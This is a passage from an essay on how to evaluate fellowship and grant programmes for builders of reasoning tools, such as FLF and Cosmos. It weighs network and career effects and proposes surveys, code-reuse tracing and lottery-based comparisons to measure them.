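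A list of working websites would miss some of what continued from these programmes. Molotnikov is studying Priori with Cathy Fang, another Cosmos grantee. Gordon used another fellow's grades to improve his writing tool. Chen went from a one-day hackathon to an incubator that invests in founders, and Stuhlmüller went from judging prototypes to advising the fellowship.

But these people were already interested in the field, and several already knew each other. Chen and Stuhlmüller had planned the hackathon together, so their later work can't be a result of meeting there. The reply is also hard to disprove as it stands, because almost any event leaves people with new acquaintances and a few ideas.

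A program could test the claim about contacts by asking participants on the first day whom they know and work with. A year later, it could ask again and count the new collaborations that had produced something, such as a paper, a tool or a job. To trace ideas, it could ask the builders of later tools which earlier prototypes had influenced them, and check public code for reuse as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Both methods would identify a project that ended but helped someone else build a better one.

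Testing the effect on people's careers requires a comparison with applicants who didn't get in. FLF and Cosmos could follow both the people they accepted and those they narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were still working on reasoning tools after two years. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would be better, because it would remove any remaining difference in quality between the groups. If the program raised the share still working in the field from 15% to 30%, a study with about 120 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. FLF had only 30 fellows in 2025, so it would need several cohorts, but Cosmos has backed 185 projects and could collect enough cases within a few rounds.
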